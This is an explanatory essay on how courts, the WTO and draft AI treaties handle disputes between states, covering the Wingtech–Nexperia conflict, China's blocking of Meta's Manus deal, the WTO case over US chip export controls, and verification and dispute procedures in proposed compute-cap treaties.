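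Whether Wingtech obeys may depend on how much of the penalty it expects to pay. The frozen assets in China are worth about $318 million, and the maximum penalty is about $331 million. If Wingtech sees an 80 per cent chance of winning in Dongguan and expects to collect only the frozen assets, the Chinese case is worth about $254 million to it. On financial grounds alone, it should then withdraw its claims if it expects to pay more than 77 per cent of the maximum penalty. But the case also lets Wingtech block a sale of Nexperia, which may be worth far more to it than the damages.

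The best argument for the Dutch order is that the Enterprise Chamber's officials can't do their job if the company's managers face ruinous damages for cooperating with them, and that suing people for obeying a court attacks the court's authority. The best argument against it is that Wingtech has lost control of a company it bought for billions, without any final finding against it, and has a right to seek a remedy in its own country. The order would have been easier to defend if it had stopped only the claims against individual executives. Because it also protects the company from its owner's claims and prevents Wingtech from enforcing a ban on selling Nexperia's shares, it comes much closer to deciding who will control the company.

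Nexperia said on 12 November that nobody had decided to reduce Wingtech's stake. The Dutch order may still make it easier to bring in new investors, which the Dongguan order is meant to prevent. Both courts have called their measures temporary, and each has tried to stop the other side from changing the ownership or control of the business before a final decision. Chinese and European courts have issued similar rival orders in patent disputes.

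Each court has the most power over the assets it can reach. The Dutch court controls the votes, and the Chinese court can reach the Chinese factories. The managers' proposal to divide the company at the Chinese border would split it in almost the same way. Wingtech would get the Chinese part, which Dutch judges can't take from it, and new investors would get most of the rest.

A neutral tribunal could avoid some of this conflict. If Wingtech and Nexperia agreed to arbitrate their claims for damages, the winner could ask courts in China and the Netherlands to enforce the award, since both countries belong to the New York Convention. The arbitrators could also value each half of the company if the parties decided to divide it. But they couldn't bind either government, and they probably couldn't take over the Enterprise Chamber's power to suspend directors. Wingtech would also have little reason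 to accept an arbitration that began while someone else still controlled its votes. It says it is open to further talks but won't accept a solution from the court-appointed managers without its consent.

### Manus: a reversal without a court

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out, with little supervision, tasks such as research or building a website. Its developers started the business in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the company for about $2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to cancel it. Meta and Manus then separated.

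Neither company is known to have challenged the order in court, and Chinese law gave them almost no chance to do so. Under Article 35 of China's Foreign Investment Law, a security review decision is final. China's law on lawsuits against the government doesn't cover decisions that another law makes final, so the companies couldn't ask a judge to decide whether Manus was a security risk. They might have argued that the reviewers had no power over a Singapore company, but a Chinese court would probably have refused to hear that argument too.

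Treaty arbitration wasn't an obvious alternative either. The United States and China have no investment treaty in force, so Meta couldn't bring the kind of claim that Wingtech has threatened against the Netherlands. Meta might have tried to bring a claim through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with China. It would then have had to show that it had invested in China, even though it had bought a company headquartered in Singapore.

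China didn't need a court to enforce its order. It reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during the review. Meta also earns money every year from advertisers in China, many of which sell to customers abroad. In 2024 it earned about $18 billion from them, nine times what it paid for Manus. Even if Meta had thought the order unlawful, it would have made little sense to risk the founders' freedom and a much larger business for one acquisition.

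A reversal like this can return shares, software and customer accounts, but not what Meta's engineers learned while the companies were combined. Manus had built its product largely on other companies' models, so there may have been few valuable weights to return, and hidden copies of weights were less of a concern than they would be with a frontier model.

American law gives companies more protection, though less than they might expect. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign takeovers, and the president can block or reverse them. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to give up wind farm projects near a navy site in Oregon. Courts may not review the president's decision under the law, but Ralls sued, arguing that the government had taken its property without a fair procedure.

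In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government should have told Ralls about the order it was considering, shown the company the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. But the judges didn't examine whether the wind farms threatened national security, and the government could have made the same order again after a fair procedure. Ralls settled with the government in 2015 and agreed to sell the projects.

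If Meta had had the same rights in China, it could have learned some of the reasons for the order and perhaps offered safeguards, such as leaving certain technology or staff out of the deal. It still couldn't have asked a judge to decide that the purchase was safe. A US lawsuit can also give the parties time for politics to change. Nippon Steel and US Steel sued in January 2025 after President Biden blocked their merger, and President Trump approved it with conditions that June, before the court had ruled.

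## Chip export controls at the World Trade Organization

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can complain there about each other's export controls. China did this in December 2022 over US limits on the sale of advanced chips and the tools for making them. The case, DS615, has not gone beyond the first step.

### What China challenged

The US Commerce Department issued the main rule on 7 October 2022. It requires a licence to send China certain advanced chips, computers that contain them or chipmaking equipment, and officials refuse applications by default. The department said it wanted to limit China's ability to obtain or make such chips and to develop AI and supercomputers. It argued that China could use these technologies to design nuclear weapons, run autonomous military systems and monitor its citizens.

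The rule also covers goods that never enter the United States. A factory in Taiwan that makes an advanced chip with certain American equipment or software may need a US licence to ship the chip to China.

China set out its objections in a request for consultations, published in Spanish as the WTO's *Solicitud de celebración de consultas presentada por China* (2022). It argued that the United States was using security as a pretext to protect its technological lead, and that the controls covered civilian goods and ordinary companies. Its evidence included a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. China also said the US control list included about 1,000 items that international agreements on dangerous goods don't cover.

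The two main claims are under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on trade in goods. Article XI forbids most limits on exports other than taxes, and explicitly mentions export licences. Article I requires a member to treat goods bound for one member no worse than the same goods bound for another. The US Trade Representative's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* also lists claims about patents, services, investment and the publication of rules.

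In *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) calls it a "surprisingly close call" whether the controls violate these articles, because nobody has won a ruling that security-based export controls do. But the wording of Article XI seems to favour China, and China itself lost a case under that article in 2014 over its export quotas on rare earths. The US defence would therefore probably depend on the treaty's security exception.

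### How far the case got

A WTO case begins with consultations, confidential talks between the two governments. If they don't settle within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel, usually of three people. The defendant can block the first request but not the second. On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on new US tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

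The panel hears both sides and writes a report. The members adopt it unless all of them object, including the winner, or one side appeals first. After adoption, the losing government has a reasonable time to comply. If it doesn't, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, for example by raising tariffs.

China could have requested a panel from February 2023, and the United States could have delayed the panel's creation by only one meeting. Instead, China widened its request for consultations three times, most recently in January 2025. The case still hadn't gone to a panel when Jaffe's article appeared in spring 2026.

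The United States took part in the talks that form the first step of a WTO dispute, but did not accept that the WTO could rule on the matter. Taiwan asked to join the talks because its companies earned 26 per cent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021. Pagán (2023), then the US ambassador to the WTO, agreed, but added that national security issues are "not susceptible to review or capable of resolution by WTO dispute settlement".

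The United States has since kept the controls out of ordinary negotiations too. During trade talks in September 2026, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the United States had taken all export controls that are national security issues "off the table". According to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), China didn't mention export controls in its list of results from that month's summit. One reason may be that China needs American chips less. The market research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026.

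On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exporters would also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which it considers likely routes for smuggling chips to China. A data-centre company in Malaysia, like the hypothetical Cedar, could therefore have trouble buying new chips even if it had no Chinese customers. The department also wants to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's chips abroad.

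Rediff's *China slams US chip curbs ahead of Trump's APEC summit visit* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for a return to consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Neither report mentions DS615 or any other step at the WTO.

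### What Article XXI allows

Article XXI(b) of the GATT allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". It lists three situations. The first concerns nuclear materials. The second covers trade in arms, and in other goods if the trade is "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". The third covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Article XXI(a) also allows a member to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security.

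The United States argues that the words "which it considers" apply to the whole sentence, including the three situations. On this reading a state alone judges both whether an action is necessary and whether an emergency exists, so invoking the exception is enough to win.

A 1949 vote supports the US view. Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was refusing export licences for goods it considered strategic, and the other GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. Jaffe finds support in such early cases for treating the exception as a powerful way around the treaty's basic rules. But the voters were governments, many of them American allies at the start of the Cold War, so the vote is weaker evidence of the treaty's meaning than a reasoned legal decision would be.

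The first WTO panel to interpret the exception, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), rejected the US reading. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and other countries. The panel reasoned that the list of situations would be pointless if a state could decide for itself whether it was in one of them, so a panel had to check this against the facts. An emergency could be an armed conflict, but also "heightened tension or crisis".

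The panel let states mostly decide for themselves what their essential security interests are, as long as they act in good faith. A state must also explain those interests clearly enough for a panel to see that they are real, and its measure must be at least plausibly connected to them. Russia easily met these conditions because of its armed conflict with Ukraine, and it won the case.

The United States lost *US – Origin Marking* (2022), a dispute over its requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". The Trump administration had introduced the requirement in 2020 because it considered that Hong Kong no longer had enough autonomy. The panel agreed that it could review whether an emergency existed, but held that an emergency required something close to a breakdown in relations, not just "heightened tension". US concern about Hong Kong was serious, but the panel found that US relations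 with Hong Kong had not deteriorated that far.

The table applies both readings to the chip controls.

| Question | US view | Panels' view | Facts that would matter for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an essential security interest at stake? | The state decides | The state decides, in good faith, and must explain the interest | Whether the aim is to limit China's military or to protect American companies' lead |
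| Does one of the listed situations exist? | The state decides | The panel decides | Who uses the chips, and how bad relations were when the United States imposed each control |
| Does the measure serve that interest? | The state decides | The panel checks that the connection is plausible | Whether the controls cover chips with little military use |
| Is the measure necessary? | The state decides | The state decides | None |

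### Which facts would decide the chip case

Under the US reading, China would lose as soon as the United States invoked the exception. If the panels' reading applied, the best US defence would probably be that the chips supply China's military. A chip that trains a customer-service program can also simulate an explosion, so the type of product doesn't establish its purpose. The United States would need evidence that Chinese companies or research institutes pass chips, or the results of using them, to the armed forces. The word "indirectly" helps the US case, but its scope is unsettled. China would point out that buyers with no known military links also need a licence. A panel might accept the controls on some buyers and reject the rest.

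The emergency argument would depend on which panel's definition the judges followed. In August 2022, two months before the rule, China fired missiles into the sea around Taiwan during military exercises. That might count as "heightened tension or crisis" under the 2019 definition. It would be much harder to show that relations between the United States and China had nearly broken down, because their trade in goods reached a record of about $690 billion that year. The controls of November 2026 would be even harder to defend as a response to an emergency, because the two presidents were about to hold their third summit of the year.

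The requirement of a plausible connection is easy to meet, but a government can fail it. In 2020 a panel decided that security could justify Saudi Arabia's ban on a Qatari broadcaster hiring Saudi lawyers, but not its failure to prosecute a company that pirated the broadcaster's programmes. Controls on the most powerful chips would almost certainly pass. In August 2025 President Trump let Nvidia sell its restricted H20 chip to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. That deal may be China's best evidence against some of the other controls, because paying the US Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to an army. The United States could reply that the H20 was a weaker model, and that selling it kept Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

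Article XXI lets the state decide whether a measure is necessary, so the panel would not ask whether a narrower rule would have worked. That review is less strict than the one in Anthropic's case, where US law required the Secretary of War to find that no less intrusive measure was available, although US judges usually defer to such findings.

### The US proposal of March 2026

In March 2026 the United States proposed ending even this limited review. It asked WTO members to adopt an official interpretation under which each state decides for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed situations exists. If a state invoked the exception, a panel would only "note the invocation" in its report. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, a blog post on trade law, quotes the proposal at length.

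The United States' two main reasons were that lawsuits about security drag a trade organization into political disputes, and that they are futile because no government will withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security. An official interpretation needs the support of three quarters of the members, currently 125 of 166. China would have an obvious reason to vote against one while DS615 is pending, though it might also want to use the exception freely.

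The Biden administration had made a similar proposal in December 2024, but that one would have let a state harmed by a security measure bring a non-violation claim. In such a claim, the state argues that the measure, even if legal, has deprived it of a benefit it could expect from the treaty. The defendant can keep the measure, but the two sides have to negotiate compensation. One question in the blog post is whether the Trump administration still accepts this remedy. The quoted part of its proposal doesn't mention it.

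If a panel found that the chip controls cost China $5 billion a year in lost benefits, the United States could keep every control and lower its tariffs on other Chinese goods enough to make up for the loss. The panel would not have to decide whether the United States was telling the truth about its security, and neither side would risk a winner-takes-all ruling. But China would have trouble proving its claim, because these claims usually come from exporters who expected a tariff cut to help them sell more. As a buyer, China would have to show that the treaty gave it reason to expect to buy a particular kind of chip.

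### An appeal that nobody can hear

Even if China won before a panel, the United States could keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Appointments require every government's agreement, and the United States refuses to give it.

On 25 September 2026, the United States blocked for the 100th time a proposal to start filling the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). It did so for the 102nd time on 24 November, when Colombia presented the proposal on behalf of 132 members. The United States says the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and has given 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It doesn't accept that the body should keep working while members discuss reform.

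The case over clean-energy subsidies, DS623, shows how this affects a winning complaint. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the United States gives companies a bigger tax credit if they build wind, solar and other power projects with enough American-made parts. China asked for consultations in March 2024 and then requested a panel, which it had not done in DS615.

The panel reported on 30 January 2026. It found that the bonus credits discriminated against imports and were prohibited subsidies, according to the South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026). The United States had argued that the credits fell under the GATT's exception for measures that protect public morals, but the panel found that the United States hadn't designed them for that purpose. ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* reports that the panel gave the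 United States until 1 October 2026 to withdraw the credits.

The United States appealed on 23 February. The next day it blocked the appointment of judges who could hear the appeal. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that this was the 95th such block. The panel's deadline therefore never became binding, and China can't get permission to retaliate while the appeal is pending. No rule limits how long an appeal can remain pending if nobody can hear it.

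The United States isn't the only country to do this. The WTO's legal director, Jorge Castro, counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). He added that many losing governments had chosen not to appeal so that the case could move on to compliance. Members have also brought 55 new cases since the Appellate Body stopped working. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), WTO head Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala calls it a myth that the system no longer functions. Both officials have an interest in defending the system, but the figures suggest that it still works when the loser would rather comply than damage the rules, which doesn't seem to be the case with the chip controls.

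### The substitute that China accepts

Governments that join the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) promise in advance to send appeals in disputes with each other to arbitration, which the WTO's rules already allow. The arbitrators for each case are chosen at random from a standing pool of ten. Their award is binding without a vote of the members, so the loser can't block it.

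China helped set up the arrangement in 2020 and still belongs to it, but the United States does not. After Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement covered 62 WTO members and 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The law firm Dacheng describes a patent case, DS611, in which the EU and China used appeal arbitration against each other.

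The arrangement can't help China in DS615, because both parties to a dispute have to belong to it and the United States does not. It can't help the countries in the US rule of November 2026 for the same reason. Brazil is a member and Okonjo-Iweala has urged Indonesia to join, but neither could use it against the United States.

China could use the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement against the Netherlands and Japan, two American allies that also restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment. Both take part in the arrangement, the Netherlands through the EU, so if China brought a case against either, the loser would have to accept the result of an appeal. No such case is known, so the empty Appellate Body can't be the whole reason for China's restraint.

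China may be avoiding a ruling on the exception because it uses export controls too, including the permits it required for Nexperia's chips in October 2025. A ruling that narrowed the exception would give other countries an argument against those controls. A loss would also let the United States show hesitant allies that an independent panel had approved its controls. Leaving the complaint at the consultation stage has almost no downside and lets China keep saying that the US controls are illegal. This fits Davis's finding that governments often file trade cases to gain leverage in negotiations, though China has never explained why it stopped.

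### Would review deter governments or protect the treaty?

The argument against review is that it could discourage a government from imposing export controls it needs. Suppose the United States learned from a spy that a Chinese company was passing chips to a missile programme. It could not show a panel the evidence without putting the spy at risk. Article XXI(a) lets it keep the evidence secret, but without it the panel might not believe there was a threat. The government might then weaken the controls to avoid losing the case, or impose them in full and face retaliation.

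This argument is hard to reconcile with the US claim that such cases are futile. If no government would ever withdraw a security measure because of a ruling, review can't deter anyone from taking one. The record so far better supports the futility claim. In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States in the Hong Kong case and in several cases over steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed the rulings to the empty Appellate Body, kept the tariffs and made its chip controls stricter the following year. Russia passed the same kind of review without having to reveal any secrets, because its conflict with Ukraine was public.

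The argument for review is that a state could escape any obligation in the treaty if it alone could judge whether the security exception applied. In 1975 Sweden limited shoe imports, saying it needed to keep a domestic shoe industry in case of war. Almost any industry could qualify on that reasoning, and the case for chips is much stronger than the case for shoes. If invoking the exception were enough, the United States could restrict exports of chips and China could restrict exports of rare earths despite their promises not to.

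Defenders of the US view can answer that governments used the security exception sparingly for decades, even though no panel was checking them. They feared that others would copy them, and they had to keep dealing with each other. But this restraint has weakened since 2018, when the first Trump administration used national security to justify tariffs on steel from close allies. Concern about how others will react will not stop a government that is willing to use security as an excuse to protect its steelworks.

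Limited review seems the better rule for most trade because it places little burden on a government with a real security reason and makes a false one harder to defend. It would probably change less for the most advanced chips, since even a panel with full powers would have to let the United States decide whether its controls are necessary. If the panel ruled for China, the WTO could at most allow China to raise tariffs on American goods. That might persuade a government to give up a subsidy, but it is unlikely to persuade one that believes the chips would help a rival build better weapons.

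## Draft AI treaties and the settlement of disputes between states

No treaty limits how capable an AI model a state may build. Researchers have drafted several such treaties, and each draft must address what happens when one government accuses another of cheating. Two drafts, from 2023 and 2025, set out very different procedures, but neither obliges a state to accept an independent court's decision.

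### The 2025 draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until it is safe. Artificial superintelligence means AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

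The draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), slightly less than developers used for some leading models in 2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

Article XI contains the procedure for disputes. A member that suspects another of a violation notifies that state, the coalition's Executive Council and the head of the coalition's technical body. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complainant can ask the Council to help decide it. The complainant can also request a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The Council can have the technical body collect documents, hold closed sessions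 with experts and recommend a solution.

If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. A state that surrenders model weights could keep a copy, which it can't do with chips. But the Council has no police or army and would depend on its members to enforce its orders.

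At first the Executive Council has only two members, the United States and China, and it can act only if both agree. They would be outsiders to a complaint by Brazil against Indonesia, but if the United States accused China, the Council would consist only of the two parties to the dispute. Neither Article III nor Article XI makes the accused state abstain, so China could block the inspection and any finding against it. Disputes between the two members, which are the most dangerous, would therefore get no third-party settlement.

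Another version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A simple majority can approve a challenge inspection, so the council could send inspectors to China or the United States over that country's objection. Scher and colleagues justify the two-member council by the power that China and the United States actually have over AI. The smaller council probably makes the treaty easier for both countries to sign, and makes a ruling against either much less likely.

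### What the draft takes from the Chemical Weapons Convention

Scher and colleagues modelled Article XI on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has 193 member states. The convention gives an accused state ten days to explain itself, and they shortened this to five because AI changes quickly. The convention's executive council can offer to mediate or suggest a deadline for a settlement. In serious cases, the organization that administers the convention can recommend sanctions and take the matter to the United Nations. Two members can also take their dispute to the International Court of Justice, but only if both agree.

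Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's 41 members vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the AI draft, an inspection goes ahead only if every member of its Council approves. A single great power can't veto an inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, though it could still refuse to let inspectors in. Nobody knows how a great power would react, because no state requested a challenge inspection in that treaty's first 25 years.

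Syria's case suggests that a majority of a treaty's members can investigate violations without a great power's consent. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into chemical attacks in Syria. The following June, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons identify the attackers. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria and Russia rejected the findings, but other governments had an official account to rely on, from an investigation that Russia could have vetoed in the UN Security Council.

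### The 2023 treaty and later proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Article XII of the draft requires states in a dispute to consult each other and try to settle it by negotiation or "other peaceful means of the parties' choice". It refers to the UN Charter's list of such means, which includes mediation, arbitration and courts. The wording is almost identical to that of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A state that consults and negotiates can reject every forum the other suggests without breaching Article XII.

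Miotti's draft treaty also postpones deciding how to check the facts. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate rules for independent investigators and an agency to verify compliance.

Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, an International AI Agency would certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and states without a certificate couldn't import advanced chips. Disputes would probably be about certificates, and exporting countries could enforce the agency's decisions at their own borders. The import ban would work best against countries that import all their chips. It would do little against the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, and would become less effective against China as it makes more of its own.

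Work published in 2026 has focused on verification and on how an agreement might end. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list dispute resolution among the tasks of an AI agreement's institutions but study only the technical measures. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the 2025 draft and considers inspectors from a technical body that certain member states would staff.

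The idea closest to a tribunal is a council of experts that would decide when states may relax the limits. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments might see such a council as a threat to their sovereignty. They could disagree with the experts about how to weigh unemployment against the danger of losing control of AI, or be more or less cautious than the experts. He suggests giving the experts narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a listed technical problem.

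### One accusation under two drafts

Suppose state A learns from an informer that state B keeps 8,000 H100 chips in an undeclared warehouse. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, 8,000 would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 34 hours.

| | 2025 draft | 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Did B have to declare the site? | Yes, because it exceeds 16 H100s | Only if 8,000 chips are a "large" concentration, which the draft doesn't define |
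| Who establishes the facts? | The technical body, and inspectors whom both A and B have approved | A and B, until states agree on rules for investigators |
| Who decides? | The United States and China, if they agree | Anyone A and B both choose |
| How long does it take? | Five days for B's explanation, no limit for the Council's decision, then 24 hours for access | No time limit |
| What if B refuses? | The Council can demand the chips, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions | A can turn to the UN Security Council |

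If state A notifies state B about a warehouse at 9 a.m. on Monday, the 2025 draft gives B until Tuesday evening to acknowledge the notice and until Saturday morning to explain the warehouse. If the Council approves an inspection at once, inspectors can enter on Sunday. That is very fast for a dispute between states, but B could have finished an illegal training run before its acknowledgement was due. While the inspectors wait, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but this wouldn't stop B from sending the model's weights out over a cable. The damage might still be limited, because Scher and colleagues set the training limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous.

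If B is China or the United States, or is protected by either, a veto can end the procedure on Saturday. A could then use Article XII, which allows a member to take protective actions on its own if it has credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and A should normally try sanctions and other measures first. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but if A is one of its two members, A can block a finding that it acted wrongly. Under the draft, the two strongest states can therefore veto rulings against them, but neither can use its veto to stop an attack by the other.

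Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines are short enough that states will wait for a ruling before they attack, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from acting for its own security. I think this is the draft's most serious weakness when the dispute is between two nuclear powers.

Under the 2023 draft, state A could call state B's leaders on a hotline and ask for talks. State B could reply that a warehouse of 8,000 chips isn't a large concentration, and no one would have the authority to correct it. State A could also report state B to the Security Council. If no permanent member vetoed action, state B could face sanctions, a stronger measure than Article XII of the draft provides.

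B might also leave the treaty. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, demanded a special inspection in North Korea after intelligence pointed to hidden plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It tested a bomb in 2006. To make withdrawal harder, the 2025 draft requires 12 months' notice, during which a departing state must hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Finke recommends only four months, because a rival outside the agreement could build a large data centre in that time. A longer notice period gives a ruling more time to take effect, but it could deter a cautious government from signing.

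### How the United States and China have treated tribunals

Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice on 9 April 1984 over its support for the contra rebels. Three days earlier, the United States had announced that its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states. The United States had promised six months' notice in its 1946 declaration, and the Court held it to that promise. After losing on jurisdiction, the United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985, and that October it withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

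In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the contras and mining Nicaraguan waters, and that it owed compensation. The United States never paid, and Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991 under a new government. One of the reasons the State Department had given for withdrawing from the case was that much of its evidence came from secret intelligence, which it wouldn't show to a court with judges from the Soviet bloc. The same objection would apply in a dispute over a hidden data centre.

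China did something similar in the South China Sea arbitration. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China joined in 1996, provides for compulsory arbitration of many disputes. In 2006 China used its right to exclude disputes over sea boundaries and military activities. When the Philippines started a case in 2013, China argued that the real subject was territory and boundaries, and refused to take part. The tribunal continued without it and in July 2016 found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources inside the "nine-dash line", which covers most of that sea. China called the award null and void and hasn't complied.

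Both states had accepted a general procedure years before, but each denied that it covered the case brought against it. Agreeing on a forum before a dispute begins, as Prawer recommends, therefore isn't always enough. But neither state rejects every tribunal. In the same year that Nicaragua sued, a chamber of the same Court drew a sea boundary between the United States and Canada, and both countries accepted it. They had jointly asked for the ruling, and the United States stood to lose at most part of a fishing ground.

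A ruling on frontier AI would be much closer to Nicaragua's case, since it would concern security and depend on secret evidence. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed an international authority for atomic energy whose punishments no state could veto. The plan failed partly because the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), proposals for an international AI agency or a monopoly on advanced AI research face some of the same obstacles.

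Finke gives a reason for more optimism. States that feared nuclear war accepted intrusive inspections by the IAEA, and he expects governments that feared AI as much to care less about sovereignty. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of members without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers open only the sites they choose. The precedent is therefore weak evidence that the two leading AI powers would submit to the same rules as everyone else.

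### Commissions instead of courts

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons for decades without a court. In 1972 they set up the Standing Consultative Commission, in which delegations from both governments met in private to discuss suspected violations. The commission could not impose a decision on either side. Later treaties had similar bodies.

In 1973 American satellites detected the Soviet Union digging a new type of silo. The Soviet delegation explained that these were launch-control posts, not extra missile silos, and the United States came to accept this. The Soviet side complained that shelters the Americans had put over their own silos during construction blocked the view from space, and the Americans made the shelters smaller.

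A harder dispute began in 1983, when the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. Soviet officials claimed that this one was for tracking spacecraft. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989, after a change of leadership, and agreed to dismantle the radar.

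These commissions are consistent with the argument that verification and reciprocity do more than adjudication to secure compliance. On this view, if each side can see what the other is doing and respond in kind, a government that values the treaty will correct a violation, while a judge's ruling won't sway a government that doesn't value it. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years, and each had to retire thousands of warheads.

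AI hardware might make reciprocity even faster. Finke describes proposals in which states hold keys to each other's AI data centres. If state A suspected state B of a breach, it could withhold its key and stop B's chips without persuading anyone. B could do the same to A, which would discourage false accusations. But a state with many more data centres would have more to lose from such an exchange, and no government has yet agreed to give a rival this control over its chips.

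The main objection to reciprocity is that it works badly when the two sides can't agree on the facts. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile whose range violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, and in 2019 it displayed the missile and its launcher to journalists and foreign officers. The United States dismissed the display because nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at it. The treaty's commission had no neutral experts to test the claim, and the United States left the treaty that year. Even a judge accepted by both sides might not have saved the treaty, because the United States also wanted to match Chinese missiles that the treaty didn't limit.

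Disputes over hidden chips would often resemble the missile dispute more than the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar, where everyone could see the building and argued only about its purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, such as B's warehouse. Sales records would help, but they have gaps. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them.

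A's evidence would therefore come mostly from informers and intercepted messages, which it might not risk revealing. A and B would need an inspector they both trust to count the chips in the warehouse. They may not need the inspector to decide what happens next, since a confirmed violation would give A a much stronger case for sanctions and B's allies less reason to defend B.

### What the US–China dialogue provides

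Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue at their summit in Washington in September 2026, after their negotiating teams had discussed AI during trade talks, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. In the Chinese foreign ministry's text, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the governments commit to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

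The White House described the results similarly but used Trump's preferred phrase, "super intelligence", and said both leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to call the technology AI.

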